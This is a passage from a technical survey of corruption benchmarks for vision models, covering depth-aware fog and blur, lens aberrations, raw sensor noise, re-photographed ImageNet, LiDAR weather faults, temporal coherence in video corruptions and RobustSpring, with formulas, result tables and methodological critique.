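| 2D and 3D | 5.32 | 5.42 | 4.94 | 24.65 |

Training on 2D corruptions lowered the error by 10% on those corruptions but by only 3% on the 3D ones. One would expect some of that difference on any test with unfamiliar corruptions. Adding 3D corruptions to the training lowered both errors by a further 8% or 9%. On ordinary photographs, the model trained on both kinds had a slightly higher error than one trained without corruptions.

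The results for ImageNet classifiers have the same ambiguity. Models ranked similarly on the 2D and 3D versions, with some exceptions. For example, Rusak and colleagues' learned noise beat AugMix on ImageNet-C, but the two were about equal on the 3D corruptions. The learned noise also lost its lead on ImageNet-C-bar, which uses no scene geometry. Researchers could isolate the effect of geometry by adding the same fog to two copies of a picture, one using the picture's own depth map and the other using a different picture's, and comparing the errors.

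Kar and colleagues made one direct check on whether their corruptions cause the same errors as real ones. Labelled photographs with real focus blur are scarce, so they used Adobe After Effects, a commercial program for high-quality visual effects, as a stand-in. From computer-generated rooms with exact depth maps, they made 200 pictures with near or far focus, using both their own method and After Effects. The pictures looked alike, and the network's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80. The correlation was significantly lower for ImageNet-C's defocus blur.

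That is good evidence for layered blur over uniform blur, but it covers only one of the eight groups of corruptions. Both methods also start from the same scenes with perfect depth, so a correlation of 0.80 with After Effects can't show how well either method matches a real lens.

### When the depth estimate is wrong

Ordinary photographs have no depth map, so Kar and colleagues used MiDaS, a network that estimates depth from a single picture, to apply their method to ImageNet and to the photographs behind COCO-C. To test how using estimated depth affects the results, they made 1,280 corrupted pictures of scanned rooms twice, once with true depth and once with MiDaS's estimates. Over three corruptions, the correlation between a network's errors on the two versions was 0.79.

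Using estimated depth therefore mostly preserves which pictures are hard. A correlation does not show whether the errors are larger or smaller overall, because it would be just as high if every error doubled. The test also used pictures of rooms, where few objects are more than several metres away, so it provides little evidence about streets.

The effect of a distance error depends on the corruption. In the fog described above, if a car 50 m away is estimated to be 30 m away, its transmission becomes 0.22 instead of 0.08. The car then keeps almost three times as much contrast as it should, which makes the test too easy. The same 20 m underestimate for a building 100 m away changes a dark pixel only from 0.90 to 0.89.

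Errors in estimated depth often cause problems at the edges of objects. If the estimated depth changes gradually at the outline of a lamp post instead of jumping, the program puts too little fog on the strip of background beside the post. This leaves a halo of thinner fog, which a model could use to find the post. With focus blur, part of the outline may end up in the wrong layer, which leaves a sharp rim on a blurred object. With motion blur, points at the wrong depth follow the wrong path, which can break an object into pieces. Windows and mirrors are also difficult because the glass and the scene visible in it are at different distances.

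Estimated depth probably suits focus blur better than fog. MiDaS gives inverse distances, $1/d$, but only up to an unknown scale and offset. The blur formula depends on the difference between two inverse distances, so the offset cancels and a wrong scale only makes all the blur stronger or weaker. The fog formula needs $d$ itself, so a wrong offset changes how quickly the fog thickens with distance.

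One way to avoid these errors is to start from a computer-generated scene. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Neural Radiance Fields*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested models that learn a 3D scene from photographs and then draw it from new viewpoints. Blender-C, one part of their benchmark, contains eight computer-generated objects with exact depth maps, which they used to simulate fog and near and far focus. However, a model's results on these objects may not carry over to photographs of real places.

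### Blur from imperfect lenses

A lens can blur a picture even when it is correctly focused. It spreads each point of light into a small shape called the *point spread function*, which is rarely the even disc that ImageNet-C uses for defocus blur. The shape may have a tail like a comet (*coma*), stretch in one direction (*astigmatism*) or have three corners (*trefoil*). It also differs between red, green and blue light, which produces coloured edges.

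Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, built a benchmark called OpticsBench from these shapes. They computed them from the theory of light waves rather than measuring real lenses:

$$h_\lambda=\left|\mathcal F\left\{P\,e^{-2\pi i\,W_\lambda/\lambda}\right\}\right|^2,\qquad W_\lambda=\lambda\sum_k A_kZ_k$$

$P$ is 1 inside the circular opening of the lens and 0 outside. $W_\lambda$ is how far the light wave at each point of the opening is from its ideal position, and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. The Fourier transform $\mathcal F$ adds up the light from all parts of the opening to give the final shape $h_\lambda$. The $Z_k$ are *Zernike polynomials*, a standard set of smooth surfaces on a disc. Each one corresponds to a type of lens error, and $A_k$ sets the amount of that error. If $A_k$ is 0.5, light from a point where $Z_k$ is 1 is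 half a wavelength out of step with light from a point where $Z_k$ is 0, and the two cancel.

Müller and colleagues grouped eight blur patterns into four corruptions and adjusted each until it removed about as much detail as ImageNet-C's disc-shaped blur at the same severity. They then tested 70 networks on a million blurred images. Accuracy still differed considerably from accuracy with the disc, and the networks' ranking changed with the shape of the blur. At the highest severity, astigmatism lowered the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 by almost 65 percentage points and that of a version trained with DeepAugment by 52.

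OpticsBench closely follows a physical model for the shape of the blur, but not for its size. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the blur in a real picture would be smaller than at the higher severities, which they copied from ImageNet-C. They suggest that such strong blur could still occur for a distant pedestrian who covers only a few dozen pixels. Real lenses also combine several optical errors, while OpticsBench mostly applies them one at a time.

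The benchmark blurs the whole picture equally, although a real lens usually blurs more towards the edges. Müller and colleagues defend this by treating each small ImageNet picture as a crop from a larger one, so the blur would hardly change across the crop. They also ignore distance, because a lens focused for distant scenes keeps everything beyond a certain point about equally sharp. For car cameras, that point is several metres away. Depth-based focus blur is therefore important for indoor photographs but much less so for views of the road.

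They also trained five networks on these blurs, using 100 ImageNet categories. One of them, ResNeXt-50, gained 21.7 percentage points on OpticsBench. The smallest gain was on ImageNet-C's disc blur, which is cruder than the physically derived training blurs and was not among them.

### Noise added before the camera's processing

A camera sensor produces *raw data*, in which each value is roughly proportional to the light that reached that point on the sensor. Researchers can add noise to these data so that the noise passes through the camera's processing, as real sensor noise does. ImageNet-C adds its noise after this processing.

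Cui, Yang and Harada (2025), in *RAW-Adapter*, introduced RAW-Bench, which applies 17 corruptions to raw data from a Nikon camera and an iPhone. Their model of a noisy raw value $y$, given a clean value $x$ and a light level $l$, is

$$y\sim\mathcal N\!\left(lx,\ \delta_r^2+\delta_s\,lx\right)$$

The term with $\delta_s$ is shot noise, and $\delta_r$ is the noise from reading out the sensor, which is the same at every brightness. Cui and colleagues pick $l$ at random between 0.05 and 0.4 for low light, and between 3.5 and 5 for overexposure. A separate noise corruption also includes the rounding error of a 12-bit sensor, which can record only 4,096 levels.

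An invented example with $\delta_s = 0.001$ and $\delta_r = 0.002$ shows why the order matters. In full light, a clean value of 0.2 has noise with a standard deviation of 0.014. With a twentieth of the light, the signal falls to 0.01 and the noise to 0.0037. If the camera then brightens the picture twentyfold, the signal returns to 0.2 but the noise rises to 0.075, about five times its level in full light. Darkening and brightening a finished picture would add none of this noise.

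Working on raw data also suits the fog formula, since raw values are proportional to the amount of light. But Cui and colleagues take the distances from Depth-Anything, another network that estimates depth from one picture, so the errors described above can occur here too. Several of their other corruptions are no more physically based than those in ImageNet-C. Rain is a layer of streaks from a standard image-editing library, and moiré (the false pattern that appears when a camera photographs fine stripes) is a striped overlay.

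Most datasets contain only processed images, not raw sensor data. *Rawgment* (2022) describes how a program can approximately reverse the camera's processing, change the light and add noise in the reconstructed raw data, and then process it again. The original image already contains some noise, which many methods ignore but *Rawgment* corrects for. If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.03 and the target is 0.05, the program should add noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, because the variances of independent noises add.

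The noise settings also have to match a real sensor. *RAWild* (2026), a study of object detection in raw images, cites a method that calibrates them to real low-light data. The method includes row noise, which shifts all the pixels in a row together and leaves faint stripes. Adding independent noise to each pixel doesn't reproduce those stripes, even if the overall amount of noise is right.

### Photographing ImageNet again

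Another way to reproduce sensor effects accurately is to take photographs with a real camera. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographed them repeatedly, with two ceiling lamps on or off. They varied the shutter speed, the aperture and the ISO, which sets how strongly the camera amplifies the sensor's signal. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs, with labels carried over from the original pictures.

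They also used it to check whether robustness to programmed corruptions carries over to a real camera. The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy after additional training on different sets of pictures.

| Additional training pictures | Clean, % | ImageNet-C, % | ImageNet-ES, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped, resized and mirrored | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Also with simple colour changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
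| Also with DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Cropped, resized and mirrored, half of them photographed from the screen | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |

Additional training with DeepAugment and AugMix raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 percentage points but lowered it on ImageNet-ES by 1.3. This is weak evidence that a better ImageNet-C score doesn't imply robustness to cameras, because the loss is small and the additional training used few pictures. Another ResNet-50 in the same study, trained from the start with both methods, scored 61.4% on ImageNet-ES, compared with 50.2% for an ordinary one. Baek and colleagues list it as also having had a larger training set, so the two methods may not be the reason for its higher score.

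Accuracy depended heavily on camera settings. The ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 86.3% of the original pictures, 80.1% of the photographs taken with the best settings, and 32.2% of those taken with automatic exposure. Baek and colleagues conclude that automatic exposure suits human taste rather than the needs of a model. The set-up may have contributed to the low score with automatic exposure, since a bright screen in a dark room is an unusual subject for a light meter.

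The 50.2% average over the manual settings needs careful interpretation for a different reason. The brightest setting in the test gives more than 160,000 times the exposure of the darkest. Some of the photographs must be almost black or completely white, and Baek and colleagues say that some have lost essential features. We can learn little about the model from errors on such pictures, as with the highest severities in ImageNet-C.

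Every effect in ImageNet-ES comes from a real camera, but the scene is a flat, motionless screen, so a slow shutter cannot blur a moving object and a wide aperture cannot blur the background behind a sharp subject. The screen also gives off its own light, whereas most objects reflect the light around them. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) presents ImageNet-ES Diverse, a follow-up that addresses the lighting. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the follow-up replaces the screen with printed pictures, which are still flat, and uses six lighting conditions instead of two.

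### Weather and faults in laser scanners

Many self-driving cars also carry LiDAR, a scanner that measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes. In *Robo3D*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied eight corruptions at three severities to LiDAR data from driving datasets and tested 34 models. They based their rules for the corruptions on "physical principles or engineering experiences", and the table shows how much the rules differ.

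| Corruption | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Fog | weakens each echo and replaces it where the fog's own echo is stronger |
| Snow | places random flakes in the air and calculates which beams they block or reflect |
| Wet ground | weakens echoes from the road according to the depth of water and deletes the faintest |
| Motion blur | shifts every point by a small random amount |
| Crosstalk between scanners | shifts a random share of the points by a large amount |
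| Missing beams | deletes all points from randomly chosen beams |
| Incomplete echo | deletes random points on cars, bicycles and motorcycles |
| Different scanner | deletes some beams and thins out the rest |

The fog model resembles the one for cameras, but the scanner's pulse has to cross the fog twice. The fraction of the echo left after reflection from an object at distance $d$ is $e^{-2\alpha d}$, where $\alpha$ is the rate at which fog weakens the beam. If $\alpha$ is 0.05 per metre, 37% is left at 10 m and 0.7% at 50 m, where a camera would still receive 8% of the object's light. Fog makes a car look paler in a camera image, but a scanner may miss the car altogether and record a point in mid-air, where the fog reflected the pulse.

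The motion blur corruption, by contrast, only loosely resembles the effect of real motion. A scanner on a moving car measures the scene over a fraction of a second, so the car's movement shifts neighbouring points by similar amounts and bends the whole scan smoothly. Kong and colleagues instead shift every point independently, which roughens surfaces. A model that handles one kind of distortion well could handle the other badly.

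On SemanticKITTI-C, a set of street scans, several recent models that label every point outperformed the baseline, an older model named MinkUNet, on clean data but were less robust on average. Robustness varied widely by corruption and dataset. One model, GFNet, had 62% of the baseline's error under simulated motion blur and 199% under simulated crosstalk. On nuScenes-C, which was recorded with a different scanner, it had 153% under motion blur and 45% under crosstalk.

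Nine of the eleven models that Kong and colleagues compared with the baseline on both datasets show this reversal. The researchers attribute differences between datasets to the scanners and how the data were collected. The pattern is so regular that another possibility is that one of the tables swaps the results for the two corruptions. If the scanner is the cause, a model's ranking under these two corruptions on one type of scanner can't be assumed to hold on another.

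## Corrupting video: what should persist between frames

The easiest way to corrupt a video is to run an image corruption program, such as ImageNet-C's, on each frame separately. For frost, this puts a different patch of ice in every frame, so the ice flickers 30 times a second. Each frame looks plausible on its own, but no real camera with a frosted lens produces such a video. The corruption lacks *temporal coherence*, meaning that it does not persist, move or vary from frame to frame as the real effect would.

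Flicker affects test scores because video models combine several frames before answering. It can make a test too easy or too hard, depending on how the model combines the frames.

### Averaging and comparing frames

Suppose a camera on a tripod films a motionless scene, and a model averages 16 frames. Each frame has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the 0–1 scale, which is between severities 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise. If the noise is independent in every frame, high and low values partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the noise in the average falls to $0.1/\sqrt{16}$, or 0.025. If every frame has the same noise pattern, it stays at 0.1.

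More generally, if the noise in any two of $T$ frames has a correlation of $\rho$,

$$\sigma_{\text{average}}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(T-1)\rho}{T}}$$

A correlation of 0 gives 0.025, 0.5 gives 0.073, and 1 gives 0.1. Averaging therefore does little to reduce an effect that partly persists between frames.

The two videos have the same amount of noise and about the same SSIM in each frame. A benchmark that redraws dirt or frost in every frame lets a model average out a defect across frames that would stay in place on a real lens.

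Flicker has the opposite effect on a model that looks for motion by comparing frames. If we subtract one frame from the next, a fixed noise pattern disappears, while independent noise grows from 0.1 to $0.1\times\sqrt2$, or about 0.14.

Real networks learn some mixture of these operations, and the scenes in their input usually move. When a camera pans, objects move across the sensor while a fixed pattern stays in place, so a model that aligns the frames by their objects can still average the pattern away. We therefore can't predict from the formula alone how much flicker will change a network's score.

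### Matching coherence to the cause

No single rule for coherence suits every corruption, because the causes behave differently over time:

| Cause | What happens from frame to frame |
|---|---|
| Photon noise | a new random pattern in every frame |
| Differences between sensor pixels | the same pattern in every frame |
| Dirt or frost on the lens | stays in the same part of the picture and changes slowly |
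| Fog | persists and drifts slowly through the scene |
| Rain and snow | each drop or flake moves along its own path |
| Camera shake | shifts and turns the whole picture along a continuous path |
| Lost data in a compressed video | damage spreads to later frames |

A particle's speed also affects how many frames it should appear in. At 30 frames per second, a raindrop falling at 6 metres per second moves 20 cm between frames, and a snowflake falling at 1 metre per second moves about 3 cm. A raindrop near the camera may cross the picture in a few frames, while a snowflake at the same distance stays in view several times as long.

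Two recent benchmarks make opposite choices for noise. *Robust Test-Time Video-Text Retrieval* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduced MLVP (Multi-Level Video Perturbations), which tests models that match videos with written descriptions. MLVP repeats one noise pattern in every frame of a video. In RobustSpring, Oei and colleagues redraw the noise for each frame, keep frost in place on each camera, and move rain and snow along paths through the scene.

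Redrawing the noise for each frame is correct for photon noise. A repeated pattern is closer to the fixed differences between a sensor's pixels, and it is a harder test for a model that averages frames. Both benchmarks use the name "Gaussian noise", but a model's results on one are a poor guide to its results on the other. The repeated pattern would also interfere with RobustSpring's task of estimating motion, because specks that stay in place suggest that nothing moved.

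Zhang and colleagues describe the same rule for their other pixel-level corruptions, which include fog and snow. The rule suits fog reasonably well, but a snow pattern that repeats exactly would leave the flakes motionless in the air.

### ImageNet-P: sequences made from a still image

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-P, the first large benchmark for stability from frame to frame, from still images and released it alongside ImageNet-C. They turned each ImageNet validation picture into sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten mild changes: Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, sliding, rotation, tilting and scaling. In most sequences, each frame is a slightly altered copy of the previous one. In the sliding sequence, for example, the picture moves sideways one pixel at a time.

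They measure how often a classifier changes its answer between neighbouring frames. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, the *flip probability* is

$$\mathrm{FP}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{F_i}{n-1}$$

Here $F_i$ is the number of times the classifier's answer changes from one frame to the next in sequence $i$, out of $n-1$ possible changes. In 2019, when the picture was gradually rescaled, ResNet-18 changed its answer between 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames, and AlexNet between 23.5%. At ResNet-18's rate, the answer would change almost five times in a sequence of 31 frames, although a person would see the same object throughout.

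The noise sequences need a different formula because each noisy frame is made by adding noise to the clean picture, not to the frame before it. Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each noisy frame with the clean first frame. If a classifier answers "dog" for the clean frame and "cat" for all 30 noisy ones, its flip probability is 100%, but it would be only 3.3% if they compared neighbouring frames. The flip probabilities for noise are therefore not directly comparable with the others.

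Stability under small changes is also different from accuracy under large ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each flip probability by AlexNet's and average the results, as they do for mCE. VGG-19 is more stable than ResNet-18 on this measure (66.9 versus 72.8, where lower is better), but ResNet-18 has the better mCE. A classifier that always answers "dog" would have a perfect flip probability of 0, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

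ImageNet-P makes each sequence by altering a single still image, so nothing in the scene moves independently. The classifiers also process each frame separately. Testing whether a model can combine information from several frames requires real videos.

### Compression, lost packets and dropped frames

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) applied 12 corruptions at five severities to short clips of human actions from two datasets, Kinetics and Something-Something V2 (SSv2). In Kinetics, the setting often reveals the action. SSv2 shows people doing simple things with everyday objects, and a model usually needs to follow the movement to tell the actions apart. The corrupted versions, Mini Kinetics-C and Mini SSV2-C, use about half the categories of each dataset.

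Five of their corruptions occur only in video. They compressed clips with the H.265 video encoder, either by targeting a fixed amount of data per second or by controlling how coarsely the encoder rounds values. They also flipped bits in the compressed file, deleted packets of data, and lowered the frame rate. Flipped bits and lost packets can damage many frames because an encoder stores most frames as changes to other frames, so an error in one carries over into those built from it.

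The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy two models lost, averaged over the five severities. 3D ResNet-50 is a convolutional network that processes space and time together, and TimeSformer is a transformer. The table includes motion blur for comparison.

| Corruption | 3D ResNet-50, Kinetics | 3D ResNet-50, SSv2 | TimeSformer, Kinetics | TimeSformer, SSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression, fixed data rate | 7.1 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
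| Compression, controlled rounding | 11.4 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| Flipped bits | 10.8 | 13.7 | 10.7 | 13.8 |
| Lost packets | 7.1 | 6.9 | 6.8 | 8.5 |
| Lower frame rate | 1.1 | 10.1 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Motion blur | 13.7 | 21.3 | 11.4 | 15.4 |

Yi and colleagues conclude that models trained on SSv2 are more sensitive to corruptions that involve several frames. For these two models, that is true of frame rate, motion blur and flipped bits, but compression did no more harm on SSv2 than on Kinetics. The frame-rate result is the easiest to explain. Dropping frames leaves the remaining ones intact, so it does little harm when one frame is enough to recognise the action.

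Yi and colleagues also trained a smaller network, 3D ResNet-18, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. This kind of training had worked well for Rusak and colleagues on still images, but average accuracy on the corrupted clips fell from 53.3% to 50.1% on Kinetics and from 42.6% to 36.0% on SSv2. Accuracy improved only on clips with shot noise or rain. Yi and colleagues suspect that noise in each frame adds false information about movement. Training another network with one noise pattern repeated through each clip would test this.

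### When changing the order changes the answer

In *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models*, Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues (2022) tested six models on 18 types of corruption at five severities, which they count as 90 perturbations. They used the full Kinetics and SSv2 test sets and two smaller ones, UCF101 and HMDB51. Five of the corruptions change only the timing: they skip frames, play the video backwards, shuffle frames within short segments, shuffle the segments themselves, or freeze frames as a buffering video does.

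Under these changes, every model kept an average of at least 93% of its clean accuracy on Kinetics. On SSv2, the convolutional network I3D kept 50% and TimeSformer kept 78%.

Playing SSv2 clips backwards had the largest effect, leaving I3D with 23% of its clean accuracy and TimeSformer with 46%. However, many of these "errors" may be correct descriptions of the reversed clip, since, as Schiappa and colleagues point out, reversing an SSv2 action can turn it into a different one. A clip of somebody opening a box becomes a clip of somebody closing it, but a model that answers "closing" gets no credit. The original label is then wrong even though every frame is clean. A higher score on reversed clips could even mean that a model is less sensitive to the order of events.

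Schiappa and colleagues' compression results differ from those of Yi and colleagues. Under MPEG-1 and MPEG-2, two older video formats, I3D kept 86% of its accuracy on Kinetics but only 54% and 41% on SSv2. In Yi and colleagues' test at a fixed data rate, I3D kept about 91% on both datasets. The two studies used different encoders and settings, which may explain the difference. Schiappa and colleagues attribute the losses to SSv2's greater dependence on time. But I3D kept a similar 58% under JPEG, which compresses each frame separately, so lost detail within the frames may explain much of the damage.

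Both studies found that transformers were generally more robust than convolutional networks, though the size of the lead varied. On Mini Kinetics-C, TimeSformer kept 86.9% of its clean accuracy and the next-best model kept 82.0%. On Mini SSV2-C, the figures were 82.1% and 81.8%. Some of the advantage depends on pretraining. When Schiappa and colleagues trained MViT, another transformer, only on UCF101, it kept 55% of its accuracy under camera movement. When they first trained it on Kinetics, it kept 89%.

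### A few bad frames in a long video

A brief fault can matter more when a model has to identify when something happened. In *temporal action detection*, the model must find the start, end and category of every action in a long video. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Temporal Action Detection Models Against Temporal Corruptions* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with faults that appear suddenly and then vanish. It introduced the benchmarks THUMOS14-C, made from sports videos, and ActivityNet-v1.3-C, made from videos of 200 kinds of activity.

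The five corruptions are black frames, motion blur, overexposure, an object blocking the camera, and lost packets. The three severity levels corrupt the middle 1%, 5% or 10% of each action's frames. Severity therefore measures how long the corruption lasts, whereas in ImageNet-C it measures how badly a picture is damaged.

The score depends on *temporal intersection over union*, the time shared by the predicted and true intervals divided by the total time they cover. On THUMOS14-C, a prediction counts as correct if the category is right and this overlap is above 0.5. Suppose an action lasts from second 10 to second 20, and a model mistakes a black frame at second 15 for the end of the action. Its prediction covers five of the ten seconds, an overlap of exactly 0.5, so it counts as wrong even if the category is right.

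Zeng and colleagues found errors consistent with this. They calculated how much the score of a detector called TriDet would rise if they removed each type of error. Removing misplaced boundaries would add 5.5 percentage points on clean videos and 8.1 on corrupted ones. The gain from removing wrong categories hardly changed. Corruption near the middle of an action lowered the score most, while black frames near its start or end slightly improved it. Zeng and colleagues suggest that models treat the black frame as a boundary, which helps when the true boundary is nearby.

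Detection scores on THUMOS14-C fell by 9.6 to 25.9 percentage points, depending on the model. Even a single bad frame per action lowered every model's score by more than one point. These scores are closer to a worst case than to an average, because Zeng and colleagues used the labels to place a fault in the middle of every action. Real camera and network faults occur at random moments and often miss the action.

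Training reduced the problem considerably. Zeng and colleagues replaced random frames with black ones, both during actions and between them, and trained models to predict similar intervals with and without the black frames. A version of TriDet improved from 61.1% to 68.3% on corrupted videos without losing accuracy on clean ones. It also improved on the four corruptions it hadn't been trained on, including from 63.5% to 70.4% on videos with lost packets. The five corruptions look different but all briefly interrupt the action, which may be why training on one helped with the others.

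### Finding the right description for a corrupted video

MLVP has 12 perturbations at five levels each, for 60 test conditions. Six change pixel values: Gaussian noise, impulse noise, fog, snow, elastic distortion, and compression with H.264, another common video encoder. Three affect objects or motion: motion blur, defocus, and covering the main object. The remaining three redraw the video in another visual style, insert a clip from a similar video, or cut the video into chunks and reorder them.

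To cover the main object, Zhang and colleagues use one model to write a caption for the video and another to find and track the objects named in the caption. The cover follows the object, which makes the video harder for the tested model than a randomly placed patch would. For motion blur, they estimate how each part of the picture moves and blur the fastest parts most. They use the same rule for defocus, although focus depends on distance, not speed.

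The insertions and reordering can also break the match between a video and its description. If the text describes a man who pours a drink and then leaves the room, a reordered video may show him leaving first. Zhang and colleagues present reordering as a simulation of lost or late packets. In Yi and colleagues' test, lost packets damage the frames but keep them in order, so the two tests have little in common.

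When corrupted videos are used as search queries, a few descriptions rank among the best matches for far too many of them. Zhang and colleagues measured this by counting how often each description appeared in a video's top 15 matches. The average count is always 15 if there are as many descriptions as videos. The counts were fairly even for clean videos, but with corrupted ones some descriptions appeared far more often than the rest. To reduce the errors without repairing the video, their method lowers the match scores of descriptions that have recently matched too many videos.

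### Does flicker matter on its own?

These benchmarks either change the look of individual frames along with their coherence, or change only the order of clean frames. To measure the effect of coherence alone, an experimenter could generate a large set of noise patterns and make two versions of every video, one with the same pattern in every frame and the other with a different pattern in each. Frames would be equally noisy in both versions, so any difference in accuracy would come from coherence. For rain, the second version could use the first version's layers of rain in a random order.

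None of the results described so far comes from such an experiment, though one may exist elsewhere. In the closest one, Schiappa and colleagues compared rotating all the frames of a video by the same angle, as if the camera were tilted, with rotating each frame by its own random angle. The table shows how much of its clean accuracy each model kept, averaged over five severities.

| Model | Kinetics, same angle | Kinetics, random angles | SSv2, same angle | SSv2, random angles |
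|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 65% | 93% | 74% | 30% |
| SlowFast | 70% | 83% | 76% | 10% |
| X3D | 71% | 87% | 72% | 39% |
| TimeSformer | 82% | 97% | 71% | 73% |

Random angles were easier for every model on Kinetics. On SSv2 they were far harder for the three convolutional networks, while TimeSformer did about equally well on both.

Schiappa and colleagues did not match the angles frame by frame. As they suggest, random turning may leave some frames nearly upright, and one such frame can be enough to recognise an action in Kinetics. This makes the SSv2 result more striking, because the convolutional networks did much worse there even though some frames may have been easier. The most likely reason is that random turning adds false movement to videos in which the real movement matters. These results are good evidence that flicker can reverse a test's result, but they don't measure how much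 flicker matters for noise or weather.

Yi and colleagues' rain results support the same conclusion. They class rain as a corruption that depends only on the content of a single frame. It lowered 3D ResNet-50's accuracy on SSv2 from 57.4% to 24.4%, while reduced contrast lowered it only to 47.8%. They think rain damages information about movement more than reduced contrast does. But real rain also moves, so only a comparison with rain that moves coherently from frame to frame would show how much of the loss comes from unrealistic changes between frames.

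### Neighbouring frames in real video

Natural video provides a check on ImageNet-P, because a real camera also produces long series of nearly identical pictures. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019), Shankar, Dave and colleagues picked one frame from each of 3,139 videos and compared it with up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds each way. They report that Gu and colleagues had earlier found that the best classifiers lost about 3% accuracy over the same span. But nobody had checked the frames in that earlier work, so an object might have turned away or become badly blurred between frames.

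Shankar and colleagues had four trained reviewers examine more than 71,000 pairs of frames. The reviewers rejected about a fifth of them, for example because of fast movement, extra blur or a wrong label. For each remaining group of similar frames, a classifier gets credit only if it is right on all of them:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{pm}\text{-}k}=1-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{b\in\mathcal N_k(a_i)}L\big(f(b),y_i\big)$$

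$N$ is the number of groups, $\mathcal N_k(a_i)$ is the set of frames similar to the chosen frame $a_i$ and at most $k$ frames away, and $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Across 45 classifiers, accuracy fell by a median of 16 percentage points from its level on the chosen frame on one dataset and 10 on the other.

These drops are compatible with the earlier 3% because this measure counts the worst of about 20 frames. If errors were independent, a classifier with a 1% chance of error on each frame would make at least one error in 18% of 20-frame groups. Errors on similar frames are not independent, but the example shows how rare mistakes add up. The worst-frame measure matters when a single wrong answer could trigger an action, such as emergency braking. Isolated errors would have much less effect on a system that takes a majority vote over 20 frames.

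More accurate classifiers also did better on their worst frames, but training on noise, blur, reduced contrast or JPEG compression did not help substantially. On one dataset, accuracy fell by 15.0 points for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 15.6 points for one trained this way. Shankar and colleagues tested this training to see whether compression damage explained the errors. The result makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the training did not include video compression.

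The reviewers removed frames with large changes in blur or position, so these datasets measure stability in good conditions. Results on them confirm that the instability in ImageNet-P also occurs with real cameras, but not whether simulated frost or rain causes the same errors as the real thing. Schiappa and colleagues collected 4,708 clips from YouTube that differ from UCF101 in more obvious ways. Only 287 are in the weather category, and many of the others show costumes, animation or unusual places, so the clips broadly test models on unfamiliar videos but provide little evidence about any particular corruption.

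## Corruptions consistent in time, depth and stereo: RobustSpring

RobustSpring tests models that match points between pictures. An *optical flow* model takes two successive video frames and estimates how far and in which direction each part of the picture moves. A *stereo* model takes pictures from two side-by-side cameras and estimates *disparity*, the horizontal shift of each point between the left and right views. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones, so disparity indicates depth. *Scene flow* models combine the two tasks to estimate how each visible point moves in three dimensions.

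Consistency matters more for these models than for a classifier, because they can match the corruption instead of the scene. If a program draws a new frost pattern in every frame, an ice crystal in one frame may resemble a different crystal 40 pixels away in the next, and the model may report 40 pixels of movement where nothing moved. Snow can cause the same problem between two cameras. A flake drawn at the same position in both views has a disparity of zero, which places it infinitely far away even if it covers a nearby face.

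### From an animated film to 40,000 images

Oei and colleagues built RobustSpring on the dataset introduced in *Spring* (2023), which consists of computer-generated stereo video from an open-source animated film of the same name. Its test set has 1,000 frames from each of two cameras, or 2,000 images. Applying 20 corruptions to each image produces 40,000 images. The RobustSpring paper's abstract gives the total as 20,000 because it counts each left and right pair as one.

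The film's 3D scenes contain exact depths and camera positions, but the makers of Spring withhold them for the test frames so that nobody can tune a model to them. Corruptions based on the true values could have leaked them, since fog that thickens with distance gives away the distance. Oei and colleagues therefore estimated both. For the camera positions they used COLMAP, a program that works out where a camera was from overlapping pictures. For depth, they ran the matching model MS-RAFT+ on the left and right views and converted its disparity $d$ into a distance $Z$:

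$$Z=\frac{f_xB}{d}$$

Here $f_x$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ is the distance between the cameras. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 6.5 cm apart, a disparity of 50 pixels means a distance of 1.3 m, and a disparity of 5 pixels means 13 m. An error of one pixel changes the nearer distance by about 3 cm, but can change the farther one from 13 m to 16 m.

On Spring frames with known depth, MS-RAFT+'s disparity estimates were off by 1.09 pixels on average. Oei and colleagues consider this accurate enough for realistic effects. Only fog, snow and rain use the depths directly. Snow and rain also need camera positions, which the team checked only by looking at whether the particles moved realistically. MS-RAFT+ is also one of the benchmarked models, so it is tested on weather effects built from its own estimate of the scene's geometry, and nobody has measured whether this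 helps it.

### What stays consistent

Sixteen of the 20 corruptions have some form of consistency:

| Corruptions | How they behave |
|---|---|
| Brightness, contrast, saturation, defocus, Gaussian blur, zoom blur, pixelation, JPEG | same settings in every frame and both cameras |
| Frost, spatter, frosted glass blur | persist from frame to frame; each camera has its own frost |
| Elastic transformation | changes smoothly, like a view through moving water |
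| Motion blur | follows the estimated movement in each camera's view |
| Fog | thickens with estimated distance, so frames and views agree |
| Snow, rain | particles move through the 3D scene |
| Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle noise | no consistency; the program redraws the noise for every image |

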